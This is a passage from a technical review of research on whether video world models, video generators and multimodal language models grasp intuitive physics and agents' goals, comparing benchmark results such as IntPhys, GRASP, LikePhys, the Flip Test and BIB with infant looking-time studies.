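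| Benchmark and rule | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| IntPhys: object permanence | 86% | 51% |
| IntPhys: continuity | 86% | 51% |
| IntPhys: shape constancy | 84% | 52% |
| GRASP: support | 98% | 58% |
| GRASP: gravity | 75% | 55% |
| GRASP: object permanence | 71% | 54% |
| GRASP: continuity | 65% | 55% |
| GRASP: inertia | 62% | 54% |
| InfLevel: object permanence | 72% | 53% |

Training made no reliable difference for colour constancy, solidity or collision in GRASP, or for gravity or solidity in InfLevel. V-JEPA failed the two InfLevel tests partly because it handles only three or four seconds of video at a time. A separate clip before each trial shows whether a cup has a bottom or a cylinder has a hole cut in it, and V-JEPA no longer had this information when the trial began. Garrido and colleagues tried relabelling the videos as if all the containers were normal. V-JEPA's scores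 rose, but so did those of the untrained networks, because the possible and impossible videos were no longer matched.

V-JEPA's failures on GRASP are harder to discount. The model did well on rules about single objects and badly on what happens when two objects meet. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions are rare in the training videos, that the model receives too few frames per second to follow them, or that a learner may need to handle objects itself to learn how they interact.

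Garrido and colleagues also tested VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two models that answer questions in words, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now well out of date. All three scored only slightly above the untrained networks. The team concludes that predicting in representation space is the key. The comparison with VideoMAEv2 supports this only weakly, because that model and V-JEPA also differ in their training videos and in what they had to predict. And PLATO's pixel errors were informative enough for it to pass its tests.

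V-JEPA does worse on IntPhys when it has to judge videos one at a time than when it compares them in pairs. The table gives error rates on the full test set, using average surprise for pairs and maximum surprise for single videos. The human error rates come from the online workers.

| Rule | V-JEPA, pairs | V-JEPA, single: visible | V-JEPA, single: hidden | People, single: visible | People, single: hidden |
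|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.3% | 8% | 28% | 18% | 30% |
| Shape constancy | 0.0% | 12% | 30% | 22% | 30% |
| Continuity | 0.1% | 8% | 44% | 28% | 47% |

V-JEPA almost never chose wrongly within a pair, but its error rates on single videos with hidden violations ranged from 28% to 44%. It did as well as or better than the online workers, who rated one video every ten seconds. The smaller V-JEPA was also nearly perfect on pairs, but had error rates of 40% or more on single videos overall. A headline accuracy of 98% therefore means that violations reliably raise V-JEPA's prediction error a little, which doesn't establish that the model could pick out impossible events in a stream of unrelated video.

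Garrido and colleagues also tested several context lengths, meaning the number of frames the model receives before it has to predict the rest. For each rule in GRASP and InfLevel, they reported the length that worked best, which favours high scores. A program that guessed on 60 pairs, made five independent attempts and reported only the best would average about 57% instead of 50%. The effect on V-JEPA must be smaller, since the benchmarks have more pairs and results at different lengths are related. The untrained networks had the same advantage, so the comparison with them is fair. Choosing a length for each rule also requires knowing which rule is being tested, and Garrido and colleagues acknowledge that an infant is never told this. When they fixed the length at two frames for every test, V-JEPA's scores fell slightly but stayed above chance. For IntPhys they avoided the choice by taking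 the lowest surprise across all lengths at each starting frame.

### How much video it takes

The full set of tutorials contains about 15 years of video, far more than an infant has seen, so Garrido and colleagues retrained the smaller V-JEPA on random samples of it. When trained on only 128 hours of video, the model was still correct on more than 70% of pairs for every rule in IntPhys.

By Johnson's estimate, infants have had more than 128 hours of visual experience by two months. But Garrido and colleagues kept the total amount of training constant, at the equivalent of 30 years of video, so the network must have gone through its 128 hours about 2,000 times, with different parts hidden each time. Infants see the same rooms and faces again and again, but they don't see the same 128 hours replayed.

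The kind of video mattered more than the amount. A version trained only on short clips of people performing simple actions with objects, such as throwing or uncovering them, scored close to chance. Videos of sports and other activities gave better results, and tutorials gave the best. Details of the training task mattered less. Hiding scattered patches of the picture instead of large blocks lowered IntPhys scores by only about five percentage points.

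### Does core knowledge have to be built in?

Garrido and colleagues present V-JEPA as a challenge to the nativist account of core knowledge. They argue that core knowledge does not have to be hardwired, because a machine can acquire an understanding of intuitive physics through a general learning method. Untrained networks with the same structure as V-JEPA score close to chance on IntPhys, which supports part of this argument by showing that the structure alone does not contain the answers.

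For machines, this claim seems right about the rules that V-JEPA passed. Those rules include object permanence and continuity but not solidity, though Smith and colleagues list all three as principles that infants observe very early. V-JEPA is thus weakest where nativists would most expect a learner without core knowledge to struggle. A model with more memory or more frames a second might do better, and that would greatly weaken this objection.

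The V-JEPA result is much weaker as a claim about infants. Like Mareschal and Johnson's much smaller network for the rod and box, the model is only an existence proof. It also learned from videos filmed by adults, who framed the objects of interest and kept them in view. Garrido and colleagues suggest repeating the work with recordings from cameras worn by infants.

PLATO seemed to support the opposite conclusion. Susan Hespos, an infant researcher who was not involved in the work, told Scientific American that it showed learning from experience goes far, "but only so far", since the model with built-in objects, based on infant research, did much better than the one without them. V-JEPA has since gone further without built-in objects. The two results are compatible if built-in objects can substitute for varied experience, because PLATO trained on a narrow set of artificial scenes, while V-JEPA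 trained on a huge range of real ones. Nobody has tested this directly by training both kinds of model on increasing amounts of the same video.

There is also a case for building in more than objects. In *A Benchmark for Modeling Violation-of-Expectation in Physical Reasoning Across Event Categories* (2021), Dasgupta, Duan and colleagues, including Baillargeon, argue that benchmarks should supply the kinds of features and rules that infants are thought to use. Their dataset labels each scene with facts such as the height of an object and whether it is taller than its container. Their model estimates these facts from the video, uses them to predict the outcome, and marks the scene as surprising if the actual outcome differs.

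The model outperformed an ordinary video network, and the reasons for its outputs are easy to inspect, unlike V-JEPA's. But Dasgupta and colleagues gave it the correct description of the actual outcome, so it never had to recognise what had happened. The paper, which appeared before V-JEPA, shows that rules of this kind are useful to a model that has them, but not that a model needs them.

### Teleported objects and changes of colour

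V-JEPA predicts as an onlooker. A world model for control also receives the actions of an agent, such as a robot arm, and predicts what they will lead to, so that the agent can plan. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, applied the violation-of-expectation method to a small model of this kind, with about 15 million adjustable numbers. If z is the code of a frame and a is the action taken, the model predicts the next code, and the training minimises

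‖ẑ(t + 1) − z(t + 1)‖², where ẑ(t + 1) = prediction from z(t) and a(t)

together with a second term that prevents collapse by keeping the codes spread out. The test uses the same kind of prediction error as its surprise score. Including the action matters, because a cube that rises into the air is unremarkable if the arm is lifting it.

They used three simulated tasks: a dot moving between two rooms, an agent pushing a T-shaped block, and a robot arm moving a cube. For each task they prepared an ordinary sequence, one in which an object abruptly changed colour, and one in which objects jumped to random positions. The jumps raised surprise significantly in all three tasks, while the colour changes raised it less, and not significantly.

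Maes and colleagues interpret this as greater sensitivity to physical changes than to visual ones. But real cubes do not change colour spontaneously either, and GRASP counts colour constancy as a rule of physics, though training did not reliably help V-JEPA with it. By that standard, LeWorldModel failed half of the test. This is probably because colour does not affect where a block will go when pushed, so training does little to make the encoder record it. According to Smith and colleagues, infants also notice colour changes later than they notice objects vanishing, though the reason may be different.

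Two other world models gave different results on the same sequences. PLDM, which also learns its own code, showed significantly higher surprise for both kinds of change in the two simpler tasks, but the increases were weaker and less consistent in the cube task. DINO-WM, which uses an encoder pretrained on a large collection of images, detected both changes in the simpler tasks and neither in the cube task. The violations a model detects thus depend on its encoder as well as on what it has learned about movement.

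The jumps were also easier to detect than most violations in infant experiments. They happened in full view, in the same simulated settings that the model had trained on, so comparing two neighbouring frames would have been enough. Riochet and colleagues' early networks could detect visible violations of this sort but failed when a screen hid them. LeWorldModel has not been tested on that harder version, in which the cube would pass behind something and come out in the wrong place.

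## Checks on surprise scores: location, probes and direct questions

A model such as V-JEPA passes if its error, averaged over the whole picture, is higher for the impossible video in a matched pair. If the violation is a ball vanishing, for example, that average doesn't show whether the extra error came from the ball or from the wall behind it. The two videos differ only in the violation, but a network's errors on them can also differ elsewhere in the picture, because its encoding of each part depends on the rest.

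### Where the extra error comes from

Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, measured the error at the violation itself, in four steps:

1. They find the first frame in which the outline of the relevant object differs between the two videos.
2. In each frame from then on, they mark the pixels where the two outlines do not match. If a ball is present in one video and missing from the other, they mark the area of the ball.
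3. V-JEPA divides the picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and processes frames two at a time. They select every square that overlaps the marked pixels in either frame.
4. They subtract the possible video's error from the impossible video's error, using only those squares.

A positive result counts as correct. The whole-picture score is the same subtraction averaged over every square. Recording where infants look, as well as how long, serves a similar purpose.

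Xu and Cai compared the two scores on 150 pairs from the test videos that Piloto's group made for PLATO. Both scores covered only the frames after the violation became visible, so any disagreement came from location. For one pair, the score was 0.0691 at the violation but −0.0169 over the whole picture. If the selected squares made up 5% of the picture (an invented figure), they would have added only about 0.0035 to the average, and an average of −0.021 in the other squares would have been enough to reverse the result. In another pair, the whole-picture score was correct by only 0.0007, although the score at the violation was −0.0318.

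| | Whole picture correct | Whole picture wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Violation area correct | 47 pairs | 24 pairs |
| Violation area wrong | 19 pairs | 60 pairs |

The scores disagreed on 43 pairs, or 29%. But the model did no better than guessing, with 66 pairs correct (44%) by the first score and 71 (47%) by the second. The model was a copy of a small V-JEPA saved early in training, and two scores that carry little information about physics are bound to disagree often. Agreement between the scores was about 89% before training, fell to 59% during training, and returned to 89% by the end. High agreement is therefore not evidence of understanding, since an untrained network shows it too.

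One V-JEPA, trained on head-camera video from three young children, was correct on about 80% of the continuity pairs when surprise was measured over the whole picture, but on only 54% when it was measured at the violation. Most of its apparent success must have come from other parts of the picture. A much larger V-JEPA, trained on about two million internet videos, scored 68% on the same pairs over the whole picture and 73% at the violation, so surprise elsewhere in the picture doesn't explain its success.

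Garrido and colleagues suggested training V-JEPA on what infants see. Xu and Cai made a first attempt with the small model, training it on recordings from cameras worn by children aged 6 to 36 months. It scored near 50% on PLATO's videos and in the mid-50s on IntPhys. However, it processed about a hundredth as many clips as the larger V-JEPA, so these scores are weak evidence about whether such video is enough to learn from.

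Measuring error where the violation occurs does not remove every confound. In one IntPhys pair, three of the four models had a larger error in that area for the *possible* video. Xu and Cai suggest, but have not tested, that this was because the possible video had a moving object there and the impossible one did not. Empty floor is easier to predict than a moving ball, even when the ball should be there.

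### Colour, brightness, stillness and support

In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested whether the kind of movement can affect surprise scores more than the violation does. They rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a hole. In each setting, the ball either stopped at platform height or kept falling.

| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
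|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible |
| Hole | Impossible | Possible |

They tested V-JEPA 2, a 2025 successor to V-JEPA, on 256 versions of this set. Its average error was higher when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, both over the hole and over the platform. The result over the hole looks like a pass, as if the model expected an unsupported ball to fall. But over the platform, the model had a larger error for a ball that landed normally than for one that passed through a solid surface, so a researcher who had tested only the hole would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

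Hristov and colleagues also chose an error threshold on separate scenes and used it to label single clips as possible or impossible. Accuracy was 81% over the hole and 27% over the platform, or 54% overall. They mislabelled about 69% of the possible clips as impossible, including every clip of a ball coming to rest on the platform.

To test colour and brightness, they used 192 simulated videos of physically possible events, such as collisions and falling dominoes. They shifted all the colours, or darkened the picture by a fifth, throughout a short segment of each video. They kept the change constant because an object that suddenly changes colour arguably breaks a rule. A constant change doesn't affect the physics, so a pure measure of physical surprise should stay the same. But both changes lowered the error of a version of V-JEPA 2. When they changed only the last four frames, the effect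 was too uncertain to interpret.

The researchers then replaced each segment with a single repeated frame. The average error was higher for these frozen clips than for the originals, even though nothing moves in them and they should be easy to predict, possibly because frozen video is rare in training. In these tests, the encoder processed each whole segment before the researchers selected the part that the predictor would receive, so some information about the later frames reached the predictor. The results therefore show what affects this score more than how well the model forecasts.

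The same team tested three world models that take actions as input, including LeWorldModel. Giving a model the wrong action raised its error, as it should, but so did recolouring the scene. In the block-pushing task, the team compared a colour change with a wrong action that altered the picture by a similar amount. For DINO-WM, the colour change raised the average error by 0.050 and the wrong action by 0.003. LeWorldModel's error also depended on the new colour. In 233 of 256 episodes, abruptly turning the block the same blue as the agent produced a larger error than an equally large change to orange.

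Maes and colleagues concluded that LeWorldModel is more sensitive to physical changes than to visual ones. That may be true for the random jumps they tested, which are much more disruptive than a wrong action, but the newer results make it hard to defend as a general claim.

Hristov and colleagues conclude that a model's prediction error can be an unreliable measure of physical surprise even when the model contains physical information and responds to wrong actions. They recommend checking that impossible events have higher errors than possible ones within each condition, and that a threshold chosen on some scenes works on others. The platform test shows that researchers need such checks before they can assume that a higher error means a less possible event. The test covers one family of simple rendered scenes and does not show that V-JEPA 2 contains no information about support.

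### Reading a network's internal activity

A probe is a way to look for physical information without using the prediction error. The researcher freezes a trained network, shows it many videos labelled possible or impossible, and records the activity of one layer for each. If h is the list of numbers recorded for a video, the simplest probe calculates

score = w · h + b

and labels the video impossible if the score is above zero. Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b. The researcher then tests the probe on videos that it has not seen. If it does better than chance, that layer contains information that separates the two kinds of video, in a form simple enough for a weighted sum to extract.

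A probe learns from labelled examples, whereas in a violation-of-expectation test nobody tells the network which events are impossible. The probe can also learn any other cue that goes with the labels, so its accuracy needs a baseline. Hristov and colleagues trained one probe on V-JEPA 2 and another on 100 simple statistics of the picture, such as the amounts of each colour and the change from frame to frame. They used IntPhys 2, a harder successor to IntPhys with more realistic scenes. The V-JEPA 2 probe was correct on 57.9% of videos (95% confidence interval 54.2% to 61.8%) and the simple-statistics probe on 50.0%. When the team left out the recoloured and darkened copies of the videos, the figures were 54.8% and 51.8%, too close to separate with confidence. Another probe was 98% accurate at identifying which of four colour and brightness versions it was given.

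Probes give much clearer results on the original IntPhys. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on every layer of three sizes of V-JEPA 2. Accuracy stayed near 50% in the early layers, rose sharply to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network, and declined towards the output. A large version of VideoMAEv2 showed a similar rise.

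The decline may help explain why surprise scores and probes disagree. V-JEPA's surprise score compares codes from the output end of the encoder, where Joseph and colleagues found the physical information harder to extract than in the middle. A researcher could test this by training a predictor on codes from a middle layer and scoring the same pairs.

Joseph and colleagues also used probes to study how the network stores physical information. They could read a ball's speed from the early layers, but its direction only from the depth where probes could also separate possible from impossible videos. A physics engine like the one in ADEPT keeps one record of each object's motion and uses it for every calculation. If V-JEPA 2 worked this way, the activity that carries direction should overlap with the activity that separates possible from impossible events. The overlap was no greater than for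 randomly chosen patterns of activity. They conclude that the network has no compact, reusable description of the scene, but spreads physical information over many features that differ from task to task.

They then disabled the parts of the network that compare nearby places and moments, but only at the depth where the information first appears. Probe accuracy on IntPhys fell from 78% to between 52% and 62%, depending on what they disabled, while accuracy at naming the content of still images dropped by at most about three percentage points. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the network computes the information there by comparing frames rather than by recognising familiar pictures.

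### Physical information inside video generators

Video generators can produce convincing videos of impossible events. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, asked whether these programs still contain information about what is possible. They studied three diffusion models, which make a video by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. At each step, the model calculates a velocity v, the direction in which to change the noisy video to make it cleaner.

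An existing video has no such history, so the researchers ran the process backwards. They started with a clean IntPhys or InfLevel video and repeatedly applied

noisier state = current state − step size × v(current state)

until they reached noise. They recorded the network's activity on the way and trained probes on it.

Probes on WAN, the best of the three generators, were correct on 81% of single videos, averaged over both benchmarks, compared with 71% for a version of V-JEPA 2. A diffusion model works on a compressed code of the video rather than its pixels. Probes on that code alone scored 50%, so the generator must have computed the information itself.

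The comparison with V-JEPA 2 is less impressive than it looks because the figures are averages over all of a network's layers, which lowers the score of a network that concentrates the information in fewer layers. About a third of V-JEPA 2's layers come before the point at which Joseph and colleagues found the information. The generators had no overall advantage on IntPhys 2, where scores ranged from about 55% to 68% across all models and types of violation.

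The result also depends on following the backward path closely. Probes on WAN were correct on 82% of videos with 100 steps but only 57% with 20 steps, even though the generator could still rebuild the original video from 20 steps with only a mild loss of quality.

Esmati and colleagues tested whether the generators use this information by adding noise to one layer at a time while a generator was making a video, then using probes to judge whether the finished video had become less plausible. Probes read physical information best from the middle and later layers, but in two of the three generators, adding noise to early layers reduced plausibility the most. So the layer where information is easiest to read is apparently not always the one that most affects the output. Because the test relied on the same kind of probe, any bias in the probes affects its results too.

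### Likelihood and geometry

A researcher can also test a generator by comparing how probable it rates two finished videos. LikePhys, a 2025 benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, does this with 650 matched pairs of possible and impossible videos in 12 kinds of scene, such as colliding balls, draped cloth and flowing water. The exact probability of a video is difficult to calculate for a diffusion model, so researchers usually add noise to the video, measure how accurately the model removes it, and treat a smaller error as a higher likelihood. The model is correct if the possible video gets the higher likelihood, so this is a form of the prediction-error test.

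In *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026), twelve generators averaged between 39% and 56%. These averages hide large, consistent errors. On pairs showing a flag, eight of the twelve gave the *impossible* video the higher likelihood about four times in five, whereas guessing would do so about half the time. As with the ball and the platform, something other than physics seems to determine the score, which helps in some scenes and hurts in others.

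Internò and colleagues proposed a measure that involves no video training at all. They take an encoder trained only on still images and turn each frame into a code, z(t). The codes of successive frames form a path, and the researchers measure how smooth it is. Three of their five measures are:

- variation in speed, where the speed at each moment is ‖z(t + 1) − z(t)‖
- variation in the angle by which the path turns from one step to the next
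- acceleration, ‖z(t + 2) − 2z(t + 1) + z(t)‖², averaged over the video

If a ball vanishes, the code changes abruptly, and all three measures are likely to rise. The video whose code follows the rougher path is classified as the impossible one.

Four encoders, each using a single measure, were correct on 78% to 81% of LikePhys pairs, well above every generator. Internò and colleagues don't claim that the encoders represent physics. Their measures give the same values when a video is played backwards, and the encoders have no memory of earlier frames. While objects were hidden, a brain signal linked to the number of objects in memory stayed high in adults, but the geometric measure fell to nearly zero. So a method with no memory for hidden objects can be correct on about four-fifths of LikePhys pairs, and a model with that score may only be detecting jerky movement.

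The headline figure of 93.3% on IntPhys 2 needs more caution. It comes from a rule that uses the answer from whichever encoder is most confident on each pair. Alone, the four encoders were correct on 59% to 62% of pairs. If their mistakes were independent, at least one would be correct on about 98% of pairs, so to reach 93.3% the rule would have to pick a correct encoder almost every time there was one. The published breakdowns also don't fit the totals. One encoder scores 61.7% overall but only 50% to 53% on each of the easy, medium and hard sets of videos. The 77.5% score for a majority vote among the encoders has a similar inconsistency. The LikePhys results for single encoders are a safer basis for conclusions.

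### Two starting frames, two futures

Every test so far gives the model a finished video. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Test*, gave video generators only the first frame and had them generate the rest. They made 300 pairs of nearly identical frames with opposite outcomes. In one pair, a box rests slightly less than halfway over the edge of a desk in one frame, so it stays, and slightly more than halfway in the other, so it falls. Two Gemini models classified each generated video by the outcome it showed. A generator passed a pair only if both of its videos showed the correct outcome, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

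The best of 11 generators, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, passed 18.3% of pairs, averaged over real and simulated scenes. On simulated scenes alone, none passed more than 5.3%. The generators showed the same outcome for both frames in 72% of the real pairs and 89% of the simulated ones. A program that always produces the same outcome passes no pairs, so scores below 25% do not mean that the generators had the physics backwards.

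A generator could also pass some pairs by reacting to every small change in the picture. To detect this, Luo and colleagues made sets of four frames in which the object moved by equal steps and only the middle step changed the true outcome. For all 11 generators, the generated outcome changed about as often on the other two steps as on the middle one. A Gemini model that answered in words changed its answer on 61% of the middle steps and 15% of the others, which shows that the frames contained the necessary information.

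The test also separates predicting an outcome from drawing it. When the prompt stated the correct outcome, the best generator's pass rate rose from 18.3% to 73.7%. Its main difficulty was therefore predicting what would happen, although even with the outcome stated, more than a quarter of the pairs had at least one video in which it drew the wrong outcome.

A surprise test cannot reveal this kind of failure, because a model might have a larger error after seeing a box float in mid-air and still be unable to tell from the first frame whether the box would fall. The Flip Test is stricter than most infant experiments in this respect, since infants too sometimes seem to judge an outcome only after they have seen it. It also requires precise measurement near a tipping point, which is a different skill from expecting hidden objects to persist. Most of the frames in the "real" pairs were edited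 photographs or staged synthetic images, for which the researchers decided the correct outcome themselves.

### Asking a model in words

A multimodal language model accepts pictures or video as well as text, so a researcher can ask it which of two videos is impossible. The answer is easy to score, but a wrong one can have several causes. The model may not have learned what is possible, or it may have failed to detect the event, retain it, interpret the question or apply what it had learned to the event.

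A right answer is ambiguous too, because it may depend on rules the model learned from text. Applying such a rule to a video would be a real ability, but it would not show that the model had learned physics by watching. The model can also tell from the question that one of the videos breaks a rule, which infants are not told.

The form of the question can also affect the answer. A model might always choose the first of two videos, a bias researchers can detect by showing each pair in both orders. They should also ask what happened in the video before asking whether it could happen. If the model says that a ball came out from behind a screen when it did not, its answer to the second question is little evidence of what it knows about physics.

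GRASP, the 2024 benchmark on which Garrido and colleagues later tested V-JEPA, was an early attempt at this kind of test. Its designers built it to test both how well multimodal language models connect words with what a video shows and how well they understand physics. Testing both helps to distinguish a model that misreads the scene from one that reads it correctly but misjudges the physics.

Language models from 2024 and 2025 did poorly on such questions, including the two that Garrido and colleagues tested. For IntPhys 2, Internò and colleagues list overall scores of 53.8% for GPT-4o and 55.6% for Gemini 2.5, compared with 57.5% for V-JEPA 2's surprise score.

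The results from late 2026 are far better, though for a different question. Luo and colleagues showed Gemini 4 Argon the first frames from the Flip Test and asked what would happen. It was correct on both frames in 87% of the real pairs, compared with 31% for the best video generator. It did poorly only near the tipping point. In series of simulated frames that approached that point in small steps, its accuracy was 74% overall but 38% for the closest frames. When the same model could write and run programs to measure distances in the image, it was correct on 93% of the real pairs and more than 99% of the simulated frames. Adding a physics simulator did not improve these results further. For these problems, the hard part was measuring the scene, and the model could already do the physics once it had the measurements.

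This does not show that current language models would detect an impossible event. In the Flip Test, the model is given a still picture and a list of possible outcomes. To detect a violation such as a ball vanishing behind a screen, it has to track the object through a video. A model could do very well on the Flip Test and still miss the violation because it receives too few frames of the video.

### Seeing before judging

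Some evidence on whether language models see well enough comes from BabyVision, a benchmark that Chen, Xie and colleagues published in *Baby Vision* in January 2026. Despite the name, no infants took part. The benchmark has 388 questions about pictures, based on children's textbooks and standard vision tests. The tasks include finding matching shapes, following a line through a tangle, and counting stacked blocks when some are hidden.

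Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. The best model at the time, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, and GPT-5.2 scored 34.4%. Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to groups of children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most models scored below the average three-year-old, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. The children all came from one school, and 20 questions is a small sample, so the comparison by age is rough. These scores are for models from the start of 2026, and current models may score differently.

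Two kinds of question resemble the infant experiments. In the first, the viewer follows one line across others and must recognize it as the same line after each crossing, as an infant must treat the two ends of a partly hidden rod as one object. On one such task, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 83% and GPT-5.2 scored 56%, but several other models scored zero. In the second, the viewer counts stacked blocks and must account for hidden ones. On the second, no model scored above 21%, while the adults were always correct.

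Chen and colleagues argue that the models turn pictures into something like a verbal description and lose detail in the process. So they made a second version of the test in which image generators answer by drawing on the picture. The best generator scored 18.3%, and none solved any mazes. Avoiding words clearly did not solve the problem, but the two versions use different questions and scoring, so the results don't directly test the explanation.

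### What a model encodes, predicts and reports

Many of these results conflict only if every method measures one thing called understanding. The methods answer three different questions.

| Question | How researchers measure it | Why a model might fail despite having the ability in another sense |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model encode? | Probes on its internal activity | The information is there, but not in a form that a simple probe can read |
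| What does the model predict? | Prediction error, likelihood, generated video | The information is there, but the prediction depends more on movement or colour |
| What does the model report? | Questions in words | The model misreads the video or the question |

Probes could separate possible from impossible videos using the internal activity of CogVideoX, one of the generators that Esmati and colleagues studied. Yet the same version had a likelihood score of 52% on LikePhys, and a later version passed only 9% of the real pairs in the Flip Test. Part of the gap may come from differences in difficulty, since each test used different videos, but a network can also encode something that its predictions do not reflect.

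GEOPHYS does not fit neatly into the table because it measures how smoothly an encoder's codes change, which can distinguish two videos even if the encoder has no information about what is possible. It is more useful as a baseline, because a benchmark it does well on is a poor test of whether a model remembers hidden objects.

The method should depend on the claim. A probe can support the claim that a network can acquire physical information from video alone, provided that an untrained network and simple picture statistics fail the same test. But a good probe result is not enough to justify using prediction error to choose a robot's actions; that requires evidence about the network's predictions.

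To connect encoding with prediction, a researcher has to change what the model encodes and measure the effect on its predictions. Joseph and colleagues disabled part of V-JEPA 2 and found that probes then read the physical information less accurately. Repeating this while recording the surprise score would show whether the model's predictions depend on that information. If the score still separated possible from impossible videos without the information, it must be responding to something else.

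## Infants and machines shown the same scenes: expectations about goals

The tests described so far concern objects, which move only when something makes them move. Infants also form expectations about agents, which psychologists define as anything that acts towards a goal, such as a person's hand or a cartoon circle. Researchers have shown infants and neural networks the same videos of agents, so they can directly compare the infants' looking times with the networks' prediction errors.

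### What infants expect of an agent

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) starts from two findings about infants. The first is that infants expect an agent to pursue an object rather than a place. In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward showed infants of five and nine months a hand that repeatedly reached for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. The toys then changed places. Infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball, even though the leftward movement was more familiar. They did not respond this way to a mechanical claw. In a later study, infants attributed a goal to a plain box once it appeared to move by itself.

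Infants also expect an agent to take an efficient path, as Gergely and colleagues found in their jumping-circle experiment. Findings are mixed for agents that were never efficient. Infants in Gergely's experiment had no expectation about a circle that had jumped for no reason from the start, but Liu and Spelke reported in 2017 that infants do expect such an agent to move efficiently if a new obstacle appears.

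### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

The benchmark's videos show a small maze from above. The agents and objects are simple coloured shapes without eyes or limbs. In each episode the viewer watches eight familiarisation trials, in which an agent behaves consistently, and then a test trial with an expected or an unexpected outcome. The unexpected outcome usually looks more like the familiarisation trials, so a viewer that responds only to visual novelty should be more surprised by the expected one.

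| Task | Familiarisation | Expected outcome | Unexpected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Agent goes to the same one of two objects, in about the same place | Objects swap; agent goes to its usual object | Objects swap; agent goes to its usual place |
| Multi-agent | Agent goes to the same object, in varying places | A new agent goes to the other object | The original agent goes to the other object |
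| Inaccessible goal | Same as multi-agent | Walls enclose the usual object; agent goes to the other | Both objects are accessible; agent goes to the other |
| Efficient agent | Agent goes round a barrier to an object | Barrier gone or moved; agent takes a short path | Agent repeats its old path |
| Inefficient agent | Agent makes the same detours with no barrier in the way | Agent takes a short path | Agent makes another detour |
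| Instrumental action | Agent uses a key to remove a barrier around an object | Barrier gone; agent goes to the object | Barrier gone; agent goes to the key |

The labels for the inefficient agent follow Liu and Spelke's result. On Gergely's result, neither outcome should be more surprising than the other.

Gandhi and colleagues also supply 28,000 training episodes, all with expected outcomes. Each covers part of what the tests require. In one kind, an agent travels through the maze to a single object. In another, it consistently chooses one of two objects, but both are right beside it. No training episode shows an agent travelling across the maze to the object it prefers, which is what happens in the goal-directed test. Similarly, the removable barrier encloses the agent in training but the object in the test.

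### The efficient-path task, step by step

An agent starts on one side of a black barrier, and an object lies on the other. The agent goes round the barrier to the object eight times. In the test, the barrier is gone. In one video, the agent goes straight to the object, a path the viewer has not seen. In the other, it follows the same curve, although nothing is in the way.

A network in this test receives a numerical summary of the eight familiarisation trials together with the current frame, and predicts the agent's next move. If it predicts a step straight towards the object and the agent moves to the side, its prediction error rises. Gandhi and colleagues use the largest error at any moment as the surprise score, and count the pair as correct if the curved path has the higher score.

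A detour also takes longer, which could affect the result, so some pairs place the object closer to the agent in the detour video to make both videos equally long. A network could still pass in a simpler way, by ignoring the familiarisation trials and always predicting the shortest open path to an object. The inefficient-agent task is partly meant to detect this.

### What 11-month-olds and three networks did

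Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, collected 288 sessions from 58 infants. Each infant did one to six of the tasks, and 32 completed all six. The infants watched at home over Zoom while their caretakers kept their eyes closed. Each video froze when the agent reached an object, and the trial ended by the usual two-second rule. The experimenter who timed the infants' looking did not know which video was playing.

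The team compared the infants with three networks, training five copies of each. Two of the networks predicted the agent's next move and differed in how they summarised the familiarisation trials. The third predicted the whole next frame.

| Task | Infants | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Looked longer at the unexpected outcome (p = 0.049) | One predicted the usual place; two had no clear preference |
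| Multi-agent | No reliable difference, but longer looking at the *expected* outcome (p = 0.071) | No difference |
| Inaccessible goal | No difference (p = 0.89) | The video network had a larger error for the unexpected outcome |
| Efficient agent | Looked longer at the unexpected outcome (p = 0.008) | Same direction as infants, but stronger |
| Inefficient agent | No reliable difference (p = 0.12) | Did not predict the efficient path |
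| Instrumental action | No difference (p = 0.85) | Larger error for the unexpected outcome, but only when the removable barrier was absent |

Infants thus passed two of the six tasks. The goal-directed result barely reached significance, but the team had found the same effect in an earlier experiment with 24 infants, which makes it more credible. The efficient-path result also appeared in both experiments, and in the second the team matched the lengths of the two test videos.

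The four null results are harder to interpret. Each task had 47 to 49 infants, a sample that would detect an effect only about half the time if the effect were as large as the average Kunin and colleagues found across 76 experiments. Stojnić and colleagues also suggest reasons for the failures. In the multi-agent task, the new agent appeared only in the expected outcome, so infants may have looked longer there because it was new. Earlier studies that found that infants tie preferences to particular people had shown the new person in both outcomes. In the inaccessible-goal task, the changed walls may have made the maze look like a different place. Infants had also never handled anything like the key, which opened a barrier for no visible reason.

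Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants expect efficiency even from agents that have been inefficient, but the evidence for this is weak. Infants did not look reliably longer at the inefficient agent's detour. The researchers rely on finding no significant difference between this task and the one with an efficient agent, which could easily result from too little data.

### Seconds and prediction errors on one scale

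Looking times are in seconds and network errors are in other units, so the team converted both to Z-scores, separately for each task:

z = (score − average score for the task) / standard deviation for the task

Suppose infants look for 14 seconds at the unexpected outcome and 12 at the expected one, with a standard deviation of 8 seconds. The unexpected outcome then has a Z-score of 1/8, or about 0.13. Suppose a network's errors are 0.30 and 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Its Z-score is 0.05/0.06, or about 0.83. (These numbers are invented.)

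To measure how closely each network matched the infants overall, the team took the difference between their Z-scores for the unexpected outcome on each task, squared it, averaged the squares over the six tasks and took the square root. A lower result means a closer match. The video network scored 0.297, and the other two scored 0.319 and 0.492. An imaginary viewer with no preference on any task scored 0.143, a closer match to the infants than any of the networks.

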